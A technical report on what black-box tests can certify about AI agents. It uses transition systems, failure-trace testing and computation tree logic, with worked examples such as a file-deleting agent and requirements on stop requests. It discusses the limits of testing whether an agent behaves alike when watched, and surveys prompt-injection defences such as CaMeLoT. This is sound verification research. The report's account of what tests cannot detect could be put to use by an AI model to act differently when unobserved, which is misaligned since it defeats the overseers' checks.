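# What black-box tests can certify about an AI agent: failure-trace testing and branching-time safety requirements

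## Agents, transition systems, tests and temporal logic

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it call tools and act over many steps. In black-box testing, an evaluator judges the agent by its inputs and actions, without seeing the model's weights or internal activity. These tests can expose dangerous behaviour. Evaluators would also like to use them for the harder task of certifying that an agent meets a safety requirement, for example that it never deletes a file without permission.

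Process theory, the part of computer science that studies how systems behave and interact, models the agent as a labelled transition system, which is a map of the states the agent can be in and the steps between them. A test is a second system that runs alongside the agent. The evaluator can write the requirement in computation tree logic (CTL), a formal language for stating what can happen and what must happen. Bruda, Singh and colleagues (2019) claim in *A Constructive Equivalence between Computation Tree Logic and Failure Trace Testing* that CTL formulas and failure-trace tests are equivalent, so an evaluator could translate any CTL requirement into tests and back.

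### A file-managing agent

An agent that manages the files in a folder might have six visible actions: *read*, *write* and *delete* act on a file, *ask* requests permission to delete, *approve* is the user's consent, and *stop* ends the session. A labelled transition system for this agent is a tuple (S, A, →, s0), where S is a set of states, A is the set of visible actions, → is a set of labelled steps between states, and s0 is the initial state. Each label is either an action from A or τ, which stands for an internal action that no observer sees. A small part of the agent looks like this.

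| State | Situation | Steps out of the state |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | The agent is waiting to open a file | *read* to s1, *read* to s2 |
| s1 | It has classed the file as worth keeping | *write* to s0, *stop* to s5 |
| s2 | It has classed the file as obsolete | *ask* to s3, τ to s4 |
| s3 | It is waiting for the user's answer | *approve* to s4, *stop* to s5 |
| s4 | It is ready to delete | *delete* to s5 |
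| s5 | The session is over | none |

The step from s2 to s4 is a fault. Suppose the surrounding software shortens the conversation history and drops the instruction to ask first. Nothing visible happens, but from then on the agent can delete the file without anyone's consent.

The agent is also nondeterministic, meaning that the same actions from the same start can lead to different states. After *read*, it may be in s1 or s2, and the evaluator cannot choose which. The model includes both possibilities without assigning them probabilities.

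A run is one complete execution of the agent together with a test, and its trace is the sequence of visible actions in it. A run through s0, s2, s3, s4 and s5 has the trace *read ask approve delete*. A run that takes the faulty step has the trace *read delete*, because the trace omits the invisible action τ.

Traces leave out what the agent could not do. In the basic model, an action occurs only when the agent and its environment are both ready for it, so an evaluator who controls a sandbox can decide which actions to allow. *The Linear Time* (van Glabbeek, 1990) describes the same arrangement as a box with a display, which shows the current action, and a switch for each action, which the observer can set to free or blocked. If none of the free actions can occur, the display goes blank, and the observer records the set of free actions as a refusal.

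A refusal is a set of offered actions, none of which the system can take in its current state. Only a stable state, one with no internal action available, can refuse anything. State s1 refuses {*delete*}, {*delete*, *ask*} and every other set that contains neither *write* nor *stop*. State s2 is unstable and refuses nothing, because the agent can still move internally to s4, where it refuses *ask*. In practice, a tester offers the actions and, if nothing happens before a timeout, concludes that the system has refused them. Gazda and Hierons (2023), in *Removing redundant refusals*, call this the standard approach.

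In process theory, a refusal is the absence of any step. With language models, the word usually means declining a request, as when a model replies "I won't delete that file." That reply is a visible action, so the evaluator would add a seventh label, *decline*, to the set A to record it.

A failure trace is a trace with the refusals written in at the points where they occurred. Its general form is A0 a1 A1 a2 A2 … an An, where each ai is a visible action and each Ai is a set of actions that the system refused at that point. If the state there is unstable, or if the observer tried nothing, Ai is the empty set, and the examples below omit it. The faulty agent has the failure trace *read* {*ask*} *delete*. It read a file, did nothing while the evaluator allowed only asking, and deleted the file as soon as the evaluator allowed that. The plain trace *read delete* does not show whether the agent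 ever had the chance to ask.

### Tests as processes

A test is itself a transition system that runs in parallel with the agent. The two synchronise on visible actions, so *read* happens only if both can take a *read* step. Either can take an internal step alone. The test has two special actions that the agent lacks. The first, γ, signals success. The second, θ, detects that the run is stuck, and it can occur only when the combination of agent and test can take no visible or internal action and cannot signal success.

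In a test for premature deletion, the evaluator lets the agent read a file and then allows only *delete*. If the agent deletes, the run ends without success. If nothing can happen, θ fires and the test signals success. When *read* has led to s1, the agent can neither delete nor take an internal step, so θ fires and the run succeeds. When *read* has led to s2, the agent can still take an internal step, so θ cannot fire yet. The agent moves to s4 and deletes the file, and the run ends without success.

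The same test can thus give different results on the same agent. Obs(p, t) is the set of all outcomes that runs of system p with test t can have, where ⊤ means success and ⊥ means no success. System p *may pass* t if at least one run succeeds, so that ⊤ is in Obs(p, t), and *must pass* t if every run succeeds, so that Obs(p, t) = {⊤}. The file agent may pass the deletion test, but it does not meet the *must pass* condition. It would if the faulty step were removed from the table.

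These two notions come from *Testing Equivalences for Processes* (De Nicola and Hennessy, 1984), which describes both systems and their observers in CCS, an existing language for communicating processes, and gives the observers one extra action to report success. These observers cannot detect that a system is stuck and then try something else. *Refusal Testing* (Phillips, 1986) introduced observations that continue past a refusal, and *A Testing Theory for LOTOS using Deadlock Detection* (Langerak, 1989) developed a theory of such tests for LOTOS, a specification language. Bruda and colleagues adopted failure-trace testing from this later work.

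A theory of testing must specify whether a system that takes internal steps forever can pass. De Nicola and Hennessy count any run that never reaches success as a failure, whether it gets stuck or continues forever. Rensink and Vogler (2005), in *Fair Testing*, object that this treats every endless internal loop as catastrophic, even when the loop models a message that is lost a few times before it arrives. They propose that a system should pass if every finite run either has succeeded or can still be extended to success. Gazda and Hierons assume that systems have no such loops, partly because a tester cannot distinguish them from a deadlock; likewise, a tester cannot distinguish an agent that reasons forever from one that is stuck.

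### Computation tree logic

The possible futures from any state form a tree, which branches wherever the system has more than one possible next step. A path is one of these futures. CTL formulas combine a quantifier over paths, E for "on some path" or A for "on all paths", with an operator that specifies when properties hold along the path. The operators are X (next), F (eventually), G (always), U (until) and R (release). Logicians usually work with infinite paths, so we treat the final state s5 as repeating forever.

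CTL also needs basic propositions that are true or false in each state. This report follows Bruda and colleagues in using action names as propositions, each true in the states where that action is available. So *delete* is true in s4 and false everywhere else in the table. The sign ¬ means "not".

| Formula | Plain reading | Value in s0 |
|---|---|---|
| EX *write* | Some next step leads to a state where the agent can write | True, through s1 |
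| AX *write* | Every next step leads to a state where the agent can write | False, because *read* may lead to s2 |
| EF *delete* | Some path reaches a state where the agent can delete | True |
| AF *write* | Every path reaches a state where the agent can write | False, because of the path s0, s2, s4, s5 |
| EG ¬*delete* | On some path the agent can never delete | True, through s1 to s5 |
| AG ¬*delete* | On every path the agent can never delete | False |
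| E[¬*delete* U *approve*] | On some path approval becomes possible, and deletion is impossible before then | True, through s2 to s3 |
| A[¬*delete* U *approve*] | The same holds on every path | False, because the path through s1 to s5 never makes approval possible |
| E[*approve* R ¬*delete*] | On some path deletion stays impossible up to and including the moment when approval becomes possible, or for ever if it never does | True |
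| A[*approve* R ¬*delete*] | The same holds on every path | False, because of the faulty step |

An action can be available without occurring. On the path s0, s1, s5, the agent could have written but stopped instead, and *write* still eventually holds on that path because the action was available.

Because each operator carries its own quantifier, formulas can describe which options are open at a given moment. AG(¬*ask* ∨ EF *stop*) requires that whenever the agent can ask, some path leads to a state where the session can stop. The file agent satisfies this formula because at s2 one branch leads through *ask* to s3, where *stop* is available, even though the faulty branch never gets there. A single path does not show which other options were open along it, which is why logicians call CTL a branching-time logic.

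The table uses the standard definition of "until", in which the second property has to become true at some point. Bruda and colleagues also require it to stay true from then on. Under their definition, E[¬*delete* U *approve*] is false in s0, because no path of the agent keeps approval available permanently.

### How finely observers can separate systems

Two agents can differ internally and still give the same results in every test of a certain kind. Process theorists compare them using preorders. A preorder is a relation that holds between every system and itself, and if it holds between p and q and between q and r, it also holds between p and r. An example is "q may pass every test that p may pass". If q is a specification and p is an agent, this means that the agent shows no behaviour in these tests that the specification excludes. Two systems are equivalent if the preorder holds in both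 directions. Bruda and colleagues write the system with fewer failure traces on the left of the preorder sign, whereas Gazda and Hierons write it on the right.

Van Glabbeek arranged eleven equivalences for systems without internal actions by how many systems they separate. Five matter for testing agents. From coarsest to finest, they are trace, failures, failure-trace, ready simulation and bisimulation equivalence. The examples below show what each adds and are van Glabbeek's, with the file agent's actions in place of his letters. A dot means "and then" and a plus sign marks a choice.

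Trace equivalence compares only the sequences of visible actions. It cannot separate an agent that always lets the user stop it after reading, *read*·(*write* + *stop*), from one that sometimes does not, *read*·(*write* + *stop*) + *read*·*write*. Failures equivalence separates them because it also records one refusal at the end of a trace, and only the second agent can refuse {*stop*} after *read*.

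Failure-trace equivalence lets the observation go on after the refusal. Compare these two agents:

- P = *read*·(*write* + *ask*·*approve*) + *read*·(*stop* + *ask*·*delete*)
- Q = *read*·(*write* + *ask*·*delete*) + *read*·(*stop* + *ask*·*approve*)

Agents P and Q both sometimes ask and then delete without waiting for an answer. P does so only on a branch where the user could have stopped it, and Q only on a branch where the user could not. They have the same traces and the same possible refusals at the end of each trace, but only Q has the failure trace *read* {*stop*} *ask delete*. Bruda and colleagues state that the failures and failure-trace preorders coincide, but P and Q are a counterexample. They also call failure traces the finest basis for a preorder apart from bisimulation, although other relations, such as ready simulation, lie between the two.

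An observer who sees refusals and can also copy the system mid-run, as often as needed, can distinguish systems up to ready simulation equivalence. A system q ready-simulates p if the states of p can be paired with states of q so that paired states have the same actions available and q can match every step of p by a step with the same label into a paired state. Two systems are ready simulation equivalent if each ready-simulates the other. For example, the agent *read*·(*write*·*stop* + *write*·*delete*) leaves open until the *write* step whether it will stop or delete, while the agent *read*·*write*·*stop* + *read*·*write*·*delete* has chosen by the time it has read the file. The two agents have the same failure traces, but a snapshot, which is a saved copy of the agent's state and surroundings, would let an evaluator distinguish them. The evaluator could start several runs from a snapshot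 taken just after *read*, and only the first agent could both stop and delete from there. Gazda and Hierons take failure traces to be the richest observations a tester can normally expect, since testers cannot normally save or rewind the system.

Bisimulation equivalence requires a single pairing of states in which, from every related pair, each system can match the other's steps. Suppose the undecided agent is given another branch, *read*·*write*·*stop*, on which it is already committed to stopping. Ready simulation does not distinguish the enlarged agent from the original, because the original can match everything the new branch does. Bisimulation does distinguish them, because after *read* the enlarged agent may be in a state from which deletion is no longer possible. To detect this, an observer must know that a branch is missing, and so must be sure of having seen every branch. Van Glabbeek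 describes a theoretical solution from Robin Milner, who designed CCS, in which the weather determines which branch the system takes, there are finitely many kinds of weather, and the observer controls the weather. Van Glabbeek agrees with those who find this power rather unrealistic.

### What it means to certify

Tretmans (1999), in *Conformance Testing with Labelled Transition Systems*, calls a set of tests sound if every system that meets the specification passes it, so that a failure proves a fault. He calls it exhaustive if every system that passes meets the specification. Most practical test sets are only sound, because an exhaustive one would nearly always be infinite, so passing them does not prove that a system meets the specification. Under Tretmans's definition, a system passes only if all possible runs of every test succeed. With a nondeterministic system, the tester may in theory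 have to repeat each test infinitely often to know that the system passes.

To certify a requirement is to claim that the tests are exhaustive, and that claim always depends on assumptions about the system. The most basic assumption, which Tretmans calls the test hypothesis, is that some transition system describes the real system correctly, even though nobody knows which one. Tests certify a requirement under stated assumptions if every system that fits the assumptions and passes the tests meets the requirement. For example, in the deletion test, an agent reads a file and gets the chance to delete it. Passing this test alone does not certify that the agent never deletes a file straight after reading it, because an agent that keeps the first file it reads but deletes the second would also pass. If the evaluator can also assume that the agent is back in state s0 before every *read*, no such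 agent fits the assumptions, and the test certifies the requirement.

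## Writing the safety requirement and sorting it by what a test can show

### From a sentence to a formula

Suppose the requirement is that an agent never deletes a file before the user approves. To write this in CTL, the evaluator has to decide what each proposition records. In the file agent, *delete* is true wherever deletion is available, which suits an action that must never happen. For approval, the evaluator needs to record whether the user has already approved, not whether the agent is ready to receive approval. The evaluator can add a proposition, *approved*, that becomes true when the user approves and stays true from then on. State s4 then splits into one state that the agent reaches through *approve* and another that it reaches through the fault, where *approved* is false. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the same technique in CTL requirements for a security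 agent, with propositions that record which tools the agent has already called.

The evaluator also has to decide what should happen if approval never comes. The formula A[¬*delete* U *approved*] requires approval at some point on every path, so it is false for a harmless agent that finds nothing to delete. The "weak until" operator, W, removes this requirement. The formula x W y holds on a path if x stays true until y becomes true, or forever if y never does. The safety requirement is then A[¬*delete* W *approved*]. Specification Patterns, an online catalogue of formulas for common requirements, defines A[x W y] as ¬E[¬y U (¬x ∧ ¬y)], which means that x is never false on any path before y becomes true.

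Ready-made templates can permit behaviour that the requirement is meant to forbid. For "P is false before R", the catalogue gives A[(¬P ∨ AG ¬R) W R], which allows P in any state from which R can no longer happen. That is reasonable if "before R" refers only to runs in which R does happen. But with *delete* for P and *approved* for R, the faulty file agent satisfies the formula. Once the fault takes the agent to s4, the user can no longer approve anything, so AG ¬*approved* is true there and the formula permits the deletion.

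Language models can do part of this translation. Nikolaou and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the prompts of 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for tool-using agents. The model picked requirements from a fixed list of forms, and ordinary code turned them into CTL. The model found exactly the required state-changing actions in 85 tasks, or 88 with credit for actions that the prompt makes conditional. Test suites and model checkers (programs that check a transition system against a formula) would not catch the remaining errors, because both take the formula as given.

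### Seven requirements

In the table below, *leak*, *delete* and *stop* are true where the action is available, and *stop* is also true once the session is over. The other propositions record events. Of these, *start*, *report* and *stopRequested* are true immediately after the event, while *approved*, *done* and *halted* stay true afterwards.

| Requirement | Formula | Can one run refute it? | Can one run confirm it? |
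|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never leaks a credential | AG ¬*leak* | Yes | No |
| It never deletes before approval | A[¬*delete* W *approved*] | Yes | No |
| It can complete the task | EF *done* | No | Yes |
| It always eventually reports back | AG(*start* → AF *report*) | Only if the run ends without a report | No |
| It obeys a stop request at the next step | AG(*stopRequested* → AX *halted*) | Yes | No |
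| A stop always remains reachable | AG EF *stop* | Only if the agent gets stuck for good | No |
| It behaves alike whether or not anyone is watching | None in CTL | No | No |

One leak refutes AG ¬*leak*. A thousand runs without a leak may make a leak improbable, but they do not confirm the formula, because it covers every path. One completed task confirms EF *done*, and failed runs do not refute it, since some other path may succeed. Some formulas that begin with E are harder to confirm. EG ¬*delete* requires a path on which deletion never becomes available, and an unfinished run shows only the beginning of such a path.

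Some universal requirements need several runs to refute. One example is the requirement that an agent either never writes or never deletes, which in CTL is AG ¬*write* ∨ AG ¬*delete*. An agent that chooses at the start of each session whether to write or delete violates this requirement, but no single run shows the violation. The evaluator needs one run with a write and another with a deletion. *Adventures in Monitorability*, by Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2019), identifies which linear-time and branching-time properties a monitor can check while a system runs, and with what guarantees. *If At First You Don't Succeed* (2023) extends the theory to monitors that observe several executions.

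The word "eventually" causes a different problem. If the agent has not reported after an hour, it may still report in the next minute. A session that ends without a report refutes the requirement, but if the agent falls silent, the evaluator has to rely on a timeout. That amounts to a deadline, so it is better to state it in the requirement. For example, AG(*start* → AX(*report* ∨ AX *report*)) requires a report within two steps, and one late report refutes it.

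Another solution is to forbid the agent from finishing before it has reported. *MENTOR* (2026), a system that checks an agent's tool calls before they take effect, blocks the final call *done* while the task is incomplete. A run in which the agent finishes too early then shows a violation, but an agent that never finishes does not violate the requirement.

Deadlines counted in steps are a problem for black-box testing because the operator X counts every step, including internal ones, which the evaluator cannot see. In a test, "at the next step" therefore has to mean at the next visible action or within a certain number of seconds.

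### A possible stop and an obeyed stop

Informal specifications often conflate two requirements about stopping an agent. AG(*stopRequested* → AX *halted*) requires the agent to obey stop requests, while AG EF *stop* requires that a stop always remain possible. An agent can meet either requirement without meeting the other.

An agent may obey every request it receives and still reach a state from which it can never stop. This can happen if the software around the model does not read the user's messages while a script runs, and the script enters an endless loop. No request can then reach the agent, and no path leads to a stop. Another agent may sometimes halt when the user asks and sometimes carry on working. A stop remains possible from every state, but this agent does not reliably obey.

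AG EF *stop* is also weaker than it sounds, because it allows anything to happen before the stop. In state s4 the file agent can only delete the file, and then the session ends, so the formula counts a stop as reachable from s4. AG E[¬*delete* U *stop*] is stricter, since it requires a path to a stop on which deletion is impossible before the stop. The file agent fails this version even without the fault, because a user who has approved a deletion cannot cancel it.

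A run that ends in a stop shows that a stop was reachable from every state the run passed through, but shows nothing about the branches the agent did not take. A run without a stop does not show that a stop was impossible, unless the agent got permanently stuck before the session ended and so could no longer stop. Recording refusals does not settle the formula in general either. A later example gives two agents with identical failure traces, only one of which satisfies the formula.

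The evaluator can avoid the difficulty by imposing a stronger requirement, that *stop* be available whenever the agent comes to rest during a session. If the agent has no endless internal loops, this requirement implies AG EF *stop*. A single refusal of {*stop*} during a session shows that the agent violates the stronger requirement.

Published specifications also confuse different kinds of possibility. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) models a host agent, which takes a user's request and delegates parts of it to tools and other agents. The paper requires that it is "always possible to reach a state in which the Host Agent replies", but writes this as EF *Resp*, where *Resp* stands for the reply. A system that can reply on one path and lock up for ever on another satisfies that formula. The correct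 formula is AG EF *Resp*, which requires that a reply can be reached from every reachable state. *Computational Tree Logic (CTL)* (Farzan, 2020) gives the standard example of this form, AG EF *start*, for a system that can always return to its initial state.

### Safety and liveness on a single run

Computer scientists call a requirement a safety property if it forbids something bad and a liveness property if it requires something good. Alpern and Schneider made this distinction precise for single runs in *Defining Liveness* (1985). They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states and a property P as the set of acceptable runs.

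- P is a *safety* property if every run σ outside P has a finite beginning α such that αβ is outside P for every infinite continuation β.
- P is a *liveness* property if every finite sequence of states α has an infinite continuation β such that αβ is in P.

"Never leaks a credential" is a safety property, because nothing that happens after a leak can undo it. "Eventually reports back after starting" is a liveness property, because an agent that has not reported yet still could. So a finite run can refute the first requirement but not the second.

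Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, Nikolaou and colleagues use the ordinary "until" to require their security agent to confirm which machine is affected before isolating it from the network. The formula combines the safety property that the agent never isolates a machine before confirming it with the liveness property that the agent eventually confirms one. A single run can refute the safety part, but it can refute the liveness part only if the requirement includes a deadline.

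However, splitting a requirement does not always help. Alpern and Schneider also proved that, if there are at least two states, every property is the intersection of two liveness properties. For example, "never leaks" is equivalent to requiring both "never leaks, or from some point on stays in state a forever" and "never leaks, or from some point on stays in state b forever". No unfinished run refutes either half, so an evaluator who tested the halves separately would miss a leak, even though one leak refutes the two together.

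### Safety and liveness in branching time

A property of single runs cannot express which options remain open, so the definitions need a version for trees. *Safety and Liveness in Branching Time* (Manolios and Trefler, 2001) provides one, and *A Lattice-Theoretic Characterization of Safety and Liveness* (Manolios and Trefler, 2003) generalizes it. In the tree version, a property is a set of infinite trees, and a partial tree replaces the beginning of a run. Cutting off some branches of a tree produces a partial tree, in which every point that is not a cut keeps all its options.

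Manolios and Trefler distinguish two ways of cutting. A finite-depth tree has all its branches cut by some fixed depth. A non-total tree has at least one cut branch, but other branches may continue for ever. This gives four kinds of property:

| Kind | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Universally safe | Every tree that violates the property contains a finite-depth tree that no continuation can repair | AG ¬*leak* |
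| Existentially safe | Every tree that violates it contains a non-total tree that no continuation can repair | EG ¬*delete* |
| Universally live | Every finite-depth tree has a continuation that satisfies the property | AG(*start* → AF *report*) |
| Existentially live | Every non-total tree has a continuation that satisfies the property | EF *done* |

Every universally safe property is also existentially safe, and every existentially live property is also universally live. EF *done* is existentially live because a completed task can be added by extending a single cut branch. AG(*start* → AF *report*) is not existentially live, because one of the uncut branches may already run forever without a report.

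By these definitions, AG EF *stop* is also universally live, because one can continue every cut branch with a stop. So even an evaluator who saw every branch of the agent's behaviour to a depth of a million steps could not refute it, unless some branch had visibly ended. No weaker, testable requirement follows from it either, because Manolios and Trefler's results imply that a universally live property entails no universally safe property except the trivial one that every tree satisfies.

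A deadline helps in testing a requirement to report, but not a requirement that a stop remain available. AG(*stop* ∨ EX *stop*) requires that a stop always be available now or after some next step. It is universally safe, because a finite-depth tree can show a state where no stop is available now or one step later. But that tree includes every step out of the state, whereas a run follows only one. So a branching-time safety property may have violations that no single run reveals.

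### Requirements that compare runs

The last requirement in the table, that the agent behaves alike whether or not anyone is watching, concerns how runs relate to each other. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced a general theory of such requirements. An ordinary property is a set of runs, and a system satisfies it if all the system's runs are in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, and a system satisfies it if the set of all its runs is one of those sets.

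EF *done* is also a hyperproperty in this sense, because it depends on whether the system's set of runs contains a successful one. But CTL can express it. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, explain that standard temporal logics refer to only one path at a time, so they cannot express many comparisons between runs. Their logic HyperLTL adds names for paths. In it, a strict version of the requirement is

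∀π ∀π′. (*act*π = *act*π′) W (*in*π ≠ *in*π′)

Here *act* is the agent's visible action, and *in* is its input without any sign that someone is watching. In any two runs, the actions must match for as long as the inputs match.

Clarkson and Schneider imagine an observer who can reset the system at any time and collects a finite set of unfinished runs, much as an evaluator does. They call a hyperproperty *hypersafety* if every violation shows up in such a set and adding more runs or extending the existing ones can't undo it. The strict version of the requirement is hypersafety because it can be refuted by two runs, one with an observer and one without, in which the agent acts differently on the same input. But it is too strict for most language models, which choose their words partly at random and can act differently on the same input even when nobody is watching.

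A more lenient version requires only that, for every run with an observer, the agent could produce a run with the same actions and no observer, and vice versa. No finite set of runs can refute this, because a missing counterpart might appear in the next run. Clarkson and Schneider make the corresponding point about confidentiality rules of this form, which a system can violate by having fewer possible runs. An evaluator who wants to compare how often the agent acts in each way also needs probabilities.

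Privacy requirements are often of the same kind. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) gives two specifications for one agent. One requires that details of an event stay private from people who are not attending, which is a constraint on information flow. The other is an ordinary temporal-logic constraint. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys the logics for information flow and similar requirements, and methods for checking them.

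### Published specifications for AI agents

Much work on AI agents uses linear temporal logic (LTL), which has the same temporal operators as CTL but no path quantifiers. An LTL formula describes one run, and a system satisfies it if every run does. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes temporal logic as the dominant specification language for verifying such agents and lists six tools that use LTL.

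LTL can express four of the seven requirements, those about leaks, deletion, reports and obeyed stop requests, but it cannot express EF *done* or AG EF *stop*. The newsletter Computer Things gives an everyday example of a requirement that LTL cannot express: it should always be possible to turn off a phone, even if its owner never does. Farzan compares two drinks machines that no LTL formula can distinguish because they have the same traces. One leaves both soda and beer possible after payment, while the other blocks one of its two buttons.

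Allegrini and colleagues wrote one of the larger specifications, with 16 properties for the host agent and 14 for the life cycle of a delegated task. These 30 properties fall into three groups according to what a run can show. Fifteen have the form "whenever this happens, that eventually follows", with no deadline. Thirteen forbid a particular state or step, so one run can refute them if the evaluator can see the states involved. Many of those states, such as a subtask waiting for another to finish, are visible only if the software logs them. The last two are EF formulas, which one run can confirm. None of the 30 requires an option to remain open throughout. Allegrini and colleagues argue in prose that the properties would guard against particular attacks, and leave checking them against code to future work.

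Nikolaou and colleagues did use a model checker. Their system, CaMeLoT, extends CaMeL, a Google DeepMind defence against prompt injection. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. In CaMeL, the language model first writes a plan as a short program. CaMeLoT turns this plan into a transition system, and the model checker nuXmv checks it against the CTL requirements before the agent calls any tool.

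Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven requirements for an agent that handles security alerts. Four are safety properties, such as opening an incident ticket before taking strong action. Two are liveness properties, such as eventually resolving or escalating every ticket. The seventh is the "until" requirement about confirming a machine before isolating it. For each requirement, they altered a safe plan by hand so that it violated the requirement. CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. CaMeLoT also caught all four unsafe plans that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote in response to prompts designed to elicit them.

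A linear logic can express the seven security requirements in Nikolaou and colleagues' paper, but not all the forms of requirement they extract from users' prompts, although they remark that it would have been enough for their examples. One prompt asks the agent to check recent transactions and change the password if any look suspicious. The resulting formula, AG(*check* → EF *change*), requires that changing the password remain possible after the check. It mixes quantifiers in the same way as AG EF *stop*. In a trial with 20 hand-written pairs of plans, six of the requirements used E, and the model checker accepted every correct plan and rejected every faulty one. It could decide these formulas because it had the whole plan with all its branches, which a black-box evaluator does not have. A verdict on one plan also does not cover the plans that the model might write for other prompts.

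Other projects check what agents did. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (2025) records agents' tool calls and compares the traces with LTL properties. *AgentLTL* (2026) does something similar with a language inspired by a version of LTL for finite traces, in which a requirement that the agent eventually report something is violated if the trace ends without a report. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) uses a richer logic that can also express time limits and refer to particular items of data, so that approval to delete one file does not count as approval to delete another. It draws on 36,700 recorded runs from AgentDojo and 483 recorded attacks from the STAC benchmark. Such checks can show that an agent has violated a requirement, but a record without violations shows compliance only in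 the recorded runs. Some systems, such as the one in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), instead apply the constraints as the agent generates each tool call.

*SENTINEL* (2025) comes closest to testing branching-time requirements from behaviour alone. It evaluates agents in simulated physical environments, combines sampled runs into a finite tree, and checks the tree against formulas from the part of CTL that makes sense for finite trees. A path to a completed task shows that EF *done* is true of the agent, and a leak anywhere in the tree shows that AG ¬*leak* is false. The tree can neither refute nor prove AG EF *stop*, because the sample may have missed a path to a stop from a state that seems to have none, and may also have missed a state from which no stop is reachable.

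## Turning tests into formulas: the published equivalence

Once a requirement is a formula, the evaluator needs tests that settle whether it is true. Bruda and colleagues claim that such tests always exist. Their theorem has two halves:

- For every failure-trace test there is a CTL formula that is true of exactly the systems that may pass the test.
- For every CTL formula there is a failure-trace test that exactly the systems satisfying the formula may pass.

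In both halves, the same translation must work for every system. Otherwise the theorem would be trivial, because one could pick an always-true formula for each system that passes and an always-false formula for each system that does not. The theorem is about *may* passing, so a system passes if at least one run succeeds.

The first versions of both translations appeared in Zhang's 2008 master's thesis, *Model Checking is Refinement*. Zhang and Bruda, the thesis supervisor, published the translation from tests to formulas in 2009. Their 2010 paper, *Model Checking Is Refinement*, covers the other direction, translating each formula into a set of tests, all of which the system has to be able to pass. The 2019 paper replaces each set with a single test and adds a second way to connect the two kinds of model.

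### Two coffee machines

Bruda and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two coffee machines:

- M1 = *coin*·(*tea* + *bang*·*coffee*) + *coin*·(*coffee* + *bang*·*tea*)
- M2 = *coin*·(*tea* + *bang*·*tea*) + *coin*·(*coffee* + *bang*·*coffee*)

After the customer inserts a coin, each machine has either tea or coffee ready, and the customer cannot choose which. The customer can take the drink or bang on the machine. Banging switches M1 to the other drink but leaves M2 with the same one. Tretmans (2014), in *Model-Based Testing with Labelled Transition Systems*, uses the same pair and points out that a customer who wants coffee can always get it from M1, by banging if necessary, but not always from M2.

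### Labels on steps and labels on states

Tests run on transition systems, which have labels on their steps, but CTL formulas describe Kripke structures, which have labels on their states. Comparing a test with a formula therefore requires converting the transition system into a Kripke structure. A Kripke structure consists of a set of states, some of which are initial, a set of unlabelled steps, and a function L that gives each state the set of propositions true there. Every state must have at least one step out of it, so that paths can continue forever.

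The simplest conversion would label each state with the actions available in it, but these labels don't record which action leads to which state. Let u be the state of M1 in which the customer has paid and tea is ready. Both *tea* and *bang* are available in u, and banging leads to a state where coffee is available, so the formula *tea* ∧ EX *coffee* is true in u. But no customer can take the tea and then a coffee, because the machine does nothing more after serving a drink.

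The compact conversion solves this by splitting states. Each new state is a pair ⟨s, x⟩, where s is an old state and x is a set of actions that all lead from s to the same next state. The label of ⟨s, x⟩ is x, and its steps go only to copies of states that every action in x leads to from s. State u splits into ⟨u, {*tea*}⟩, which leads to the end of the session, and ⟨u, {*bang*}⟩, which leads to the state with coffee. If both actions led to the same state, one copy could have both actions in its label. A state with no available actions gets an empty label and a step back to itself.

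After u is split, no copy carries both *tea* and *bang*, although both are available in u. Bruda and Zhang therefore evaluate formulas on the whole set of copies. An action is true of the set if at least one copy carries it, ¬f is true if f is not, and f ∧ g is true if both f and g are. This makes *tea* ∧ *bang* true of u, as it should be.

However, *tea* ∧ EX *coffee* is again true, because one copy supplies *tea* and the other supplies EX *coffee*. To describe taking tea and then coffee, we must evaluate both parts of the formula in the same copy. But to say that an action is unavailable, we must check all the copies. For example, the copy ⟨u, {*tea*}⟩ does not carry *bang*, even though the customer can still bang on the machine.

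The second conversion, from the 2019 paper, avoids splitting. It inserts a new state for each action and uses an extra label, Δ, for states that do not represent actions. The path from u to the end of the session then passes through a state labelled *tea*, and the path to the coffee passes through a state labelled *bang*. In u, the formula EX *tea* is true if tea is available, and EX(*tea* ∧ EX EX *coffee*) is true if the customer can take tea and afterwards have coffee available. The second formula is correctly false in u. The resulting structure is larger, and each step of the machine takes two moves, so each "X" in the original requirement must become two.

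Internal actions complicate both conversions. Bruda and Zhang's compact conversion counts an action as available if the system can reach it by internal steps alone. In the file agent, *delete* would count as available in s2, because the fault leads from s2 to s4 without any visible action.

### From a test to a formula

Bruda and colleagues write tests in a small language taken from LOTOS. The test `pass` signals success immediately, and `stop` does nothing, so a run that reaches it ends without success. (This `stop` is unrelated to the file agent's action *stop*.) The test `a;t` performs the action a together with the system and then continues as t, while `i;t` takes an internal step of its own and then continues as t. The sign □ marks a choice between two tests, and `θ;t` continues as t if the run is otherwise stuck.

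The translation, written ψ here, works from the outside of the test inwards.

| Test | Formula | Why they match |
|---|---|---|
| `pass` | ⊤ (always true) | Every system passes |
| `stop` | ⊥ (always false) | No system passes |
| `i;t` | ψ(t) | The test reaches t without the system's help |
| `a;t` | a ∧ EX ψ(t) | The system can perform a and may pass t afterwards |
| `t □ u`, with no θ at the start of either | ψ(t) ∨ ψ(u) | One successful run through either branch is enough |
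| `t □ θ;u`, where t starts with one of the actions b1, …, bn | ψ(t) ∨ (¬b1 ∧ … ∧ ¬bn ∧ ψ(u)) | Either a run through t succeeds, or none of the offered actions is available and the system may pass u |

In the row for `a;t`, both parts of the formula apply to the same copy of the state. On the larger structure, the formula is EX(a ∧ EX ψ(t)), which links the action to its result without a special rule.

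The last row is the most important because it turns a refusal into a logical statement. A refusal requires all the offered actions to be unavailable. Zhang's thesis has ¬(a1 ∧ … ∧ an) here, which is too weak because it requires only that at least one of them be unavailable. If a test offers tea and coffee to a machine that has only tea, this formula is true, but the machine serves the tea and θ cannot occur.

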